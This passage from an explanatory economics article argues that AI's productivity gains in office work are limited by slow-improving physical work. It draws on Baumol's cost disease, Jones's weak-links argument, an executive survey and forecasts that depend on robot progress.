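| Ten times as fast | 182 | 91% |
| Takes no time | 200 | 100% |

As in the mechanic's garage, speeding up office work alone can at most double output. Once office work is ten times as fast, doubling its speed again adds 5% to output, while making physical work 10% faster adds 9%. A modest improvement in robots therefore raises output more as AI gets better at office work.

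The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in the 1960s. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs. Live music therefore becomes more expensive compared with factory goods. Because of this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, activities with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of spending. If AI makes accountants far more productive, an hour of a plumber's time should become more expensive, even though the plumber works no faster.

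In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations 34% higher. Workers in those other occupations gain because everyone else's output depends on their work, which AI can't do.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, calls the slow tasks weak links. The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold, no matter how well its other parts worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. In a talk on the same work, he calculated that unlimited free software would make the United States just 2% richer, because software accounts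 for 2% of GDP.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all inputs to production. GDP would rise by only 19%, compared with 100% in the half-and-half example. The results differ because of two assumptions, which affect the outcome more than how good the AI is.

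One factor is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies and customers use more of something when it becomes cheaper. If it is zero, they need office and physical work in fixed proportions. The other factor is what the former office workers do next. The table shows the results of a standard formula for an economy in which office work, half of all inputs, becomes free and unlimited.

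| Elasticity | Rise in output if office workers do nothing else | Rise in output if they all move to physical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

Jones's 19% corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, assuming nobody changes jobs. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below one to above one. If the elasticity were above one, unlimited office work would make output unlimited, which seems impossible as long as people need food and houses.

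The right-hand column is too optimistic because an accountant needs time to become an electrician. Korinek and colleagues allow for the time people need to find work in another occupation, and in their extreme scenario nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Training and licensing for manual trades could therefore affect how much the economy gains from AI in offices.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used US data since 1950 to study how weak links affected past growth. They estimate that if machines had kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did in 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. This supports the view that another decade of better office AI would matter less than extending automation to physical tasks. However, they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks companies automated and when,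 a step they call heroic.

They also simulated future economic growth, which reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. This happens only after machines have taken over the last weak links, so in practice the scenario needs very capable robots.

### Ways around the bottleneck

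Companies can reorganise physical work so that more of it suits machines. For example, a robot has a better chance of making wall panels in a factory than on a muddy site. The order of the steps matters too. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps and find that the gain from AI depends on whether the steps that suit it are next to each other.

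Suppose AI can do three steps of a repair, saving eight minutes on each, but a mechanic needs five minutes to check the result each time before taking over from the AI. If physical steps separate the three, the mechanic checks three times and saves nine minutes in total. If the garage can group the three steps together, the mechanic checks once and saves 19 minutes, with the same AI and the same physical work. Some repairs can't be regrouped this way, because the mechanic has to take the seat out before finishing the diagnosis.

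AI could also speed up the development of robots. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", meaning it makes research more productive. They mention Nvidia software that helps developers connect AI models to robots, and the use of AI to plan production lines and predict when machines will need maintenance. If AI helps bring forward a durable robot hand by several years, the benefit to physical work could exceed the benefit of AI in offices.

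But research also has weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites work by Aghion and colleagues, who found that even if AI replaced people in generating ideas, growth would still depend on the sectors that are hardest to improve. An AI model might design a robot hand in an afternoon, but testing it for wear over 20,000 hours takes more than two years. Testing 100 hands at once for 200 hours each wouldn't reveal a part that fails after 10,000 hours. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, resources for research rise by about a third by 2030, yet the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. They think this is probably a lower bound because the model leaves out some ways in which research and automation speed each other up.

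If office work becomes cheap, people may also buy more of what offices produce and less of what needs physical work. A video call, for example, can replace a business trip. Such changes raise the elasticity in the calculation above. The history of computing suggests a limit, though. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. People bought far more computing as it became cheaper, but average US income kept growing at about 2% a year.

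The most direct reply is that robots will remove the bottleneck. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so forecasters should focus on when general-purpose robots will arrive. The post also notes that Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Jones would probably agree with the first point, since growth also explodes in his simulations once machines do everything. He and Bayesian Investor disagree mainly about how soon that could happen.

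Two theoretical papers reach opposite conclusions about whether the physical bottleneck lasts. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines eventually take over all tasks. Automation outpaces Baumol's cost disease in this model because machines improve at the next task in line as fast as at the tasks they already do. AI hasn't improved that evenly so far, since language models have had far more data to learn from than robots. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential physical tasks are bottlenecks. If one of them can't be automated at any price, people keep working however much computing power the economy has. If computing power is limited, people also keep working when automating such a task costs too much. Both conclusions depend largely on what the models assume about physical work, so the performance and price of real robots are better evidence than either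 paper.

### What executives report

Most companies have not used AI long enough to test these theories, but some have begun to estimate its effects. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had changed output per worker and, separately, revenue and employment.

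Executives said AI had raised output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025, but the changes they reported in revenue and employment implied only 0.6%. For 2026, they expected gains of 3.0% by the first measure and 1.8% by the second. Baslandze and colleagues think the measures differ because better quality and faster work take time to increase sales. This is plausible, since the gain executives perceived in 2025 is close to the gain they expected by the second measure in 2026. But executives may also overestimate the benefit, as the software developers in METR's early trial did.

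The table shows the answers by sector, with the lower, revenue-based measure of productivity.

| Sector | Firms investing in AI, 2025 | Firms planning to invest, 2026 | Productivity gain from AI, 2025 | Expected effect of AI on employment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities | 48% | 81% | About 0.4% | −0.3% |
| Low-skill services, such as shops, hotels and transport | 55% | 82% | About 0.4% | −0.1% |
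| High-skill services, such as health care, education and software | 66% | 91% | About 0.8% | −0.5% |
| Finance | 59% | 82% | About 0.8% | −1.2% |

Manufacturing and construction gained about half as much as finance, partly because fewer of their firms had invested. If firms that hadn't invested gained nothing, those that had invested gained about 0.8% in manufacturing and construction and 1.4% in finance. For 2026, the firms that had invested expected gains of 1.8% in manufacturing and construction and 3.3% in finance. So the companies that employ most hands-on workers report gains, but smaller ones than financial firms report.

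These averages are rough. Executives chose from ranges such as "1 to 5%", which the researchers counted as 3%. An average of 0.6% could therefore mean that one firm in five chose that range and the rest reported no change. The median firm's gain was zero. The survey also combines factories with building sites, which differ in most of the things that affect automation.

The executives' answers put total factor productivity growth at 0.5% in 2025 on the revenue-based measure, with another 1.5% expected in 2026. Together, these gains are three times Acemoglu's limit for a decade. But some of the extra revenue may come from competitors, as it did for firms that adopted robots, and so add nothing to national output. Firms whose executives wanted AI to help them reach customers reported some of the largest gains.

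### Why sector figures can't isolate generative AI

A factory employs accountants, buyers, engineers and salespeople as well as machine operators. If 30% of its staff work at desks, a 1.3% gain in their productivity would produce the 0.4% gain that executives in manufacturing and construction reported, even if nothing changed on the factory floor.

The survey suggests that much of the gain comes from office work. Executives most often named marketing and product development as the tasks where AI helped. Firms that had invested in AI to make production more efficient saw no larger revenue-based gains in 2025 than other firms that invested in AI, though they expected to in 2026. Gains from physical automation could also be mistaken for office gains, because a hospital counts as a high-skill service even if its gains come from robots that move laundry.

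Official productivity statistics have the same weakness. A builder's output per hour counts everyone's hours, including those spent writing bids. It also depends on how busy the company is, what it builds and how well statisticians measure prices. Any of these can easily change output per hour by more than 0.4% in a year, so a 0.4% gain from AI wouldn't be noticeable.

The figures also combine different technologies. In the same year, a car factory might install conventional robots, subscribe to a chatbot and use older software to schedule deliveries. Even "AI" in the executives' survey could include more than generative AI.

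US productivity growth picked up in 2024 and 2025, and some economists attribute part of this to AI, but Baslandze and colleagues consider AI's role uncertain. They cite estimates by Aghion and Bunel that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. A second method, based on earlier technological revolutions, gave 0.8 to 1.3 points for overall productivity growth. The high end of the first range is more than 15 times the low end, which is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

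By some estimates, AI investment accounted for a large share of US GDP growth in 2025, comparable to what computers and software contributed during the dot-com boom. These estimates measure spending on things such as data centres and chips, not how much more their users produce. Much of that spending pays for physical work, such as pouring concrete and installing cables, so AI can raise demand for builders well before it makes them more productive.

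Comparing two similar factories that use the same office software, when only one gives its machine operators an AI assistant, would show more about AI's effect on hands-on work than any table of national statistics.

### Forecasts that assume capable robots

Some forecasts allow for rapid progress in robotics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year by 2030, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%.

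Economists in the survey also gave a 47% chance to its moderate scenario for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In that scenario, AI can complete coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks. Figure's robots came fairly close to meeting the robot requirement in September 2026, when they completed 56% of their chores in unfamiliar homes. The scenario doesn't require that many people be able to afford such robots.

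In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* says this includes robots able to navigate any home or factory. The median economist still expected growth of only 3.3% by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Ten years of growth at 4% would leave the economy 21% larger than ten years at 2%, which is a large gain but far from explosive growth.

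| Forecast | What it assumes about robots | Growth or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No contribution from robots | Productivity up by at most 0.66% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, middle scenario | No rapid progress | GDP 8.3% higher by 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | No rapid progress | GDP 32% higher by 2030, growing by 15% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario | Better than people at many physical tasks by 2030 | GDP growth of about 4% a year |
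| Jones and Tonetti, fast automation | Machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth around 2060 |

Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, which has no better robots, shows much faster growth than the scenario with better robots in Karger and colleagues' survey. Korinek and colleagues assume that companies use AI for a large share of office work within four years and that investment expands to match. Economists in the survey expected delays while companies redesign their work, regulators adapt, and builders put up data centres and power plants. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will improve. Korinek and colleagues work for or with the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, though they attach no probabilities to their scenarios.

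Robots would also spread more slowly than chatbots. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze and colleagues compare most companies' use of AI to renting. Firms pay for subscriptions and need little equipment of their own, so extra capital per worker explains only about 15% of the productivity gain. Factories, by contrast, have to buy or lease robots, which must first be built.

Even if a robot as capable as a person went on sale tomorrow, most physical work would still depend on people for years while factories built enough robots. Shipments of humanoid robots passed 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. If they reach 50,000 for the year and then double every year, total shipments would not pass 40 million, about the number of hands-on workers in the United States alone, until 2035. The wait could be shorter, because shipments have recently grown faster than that and many physical jobs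 suit simpler machines than humanoids.
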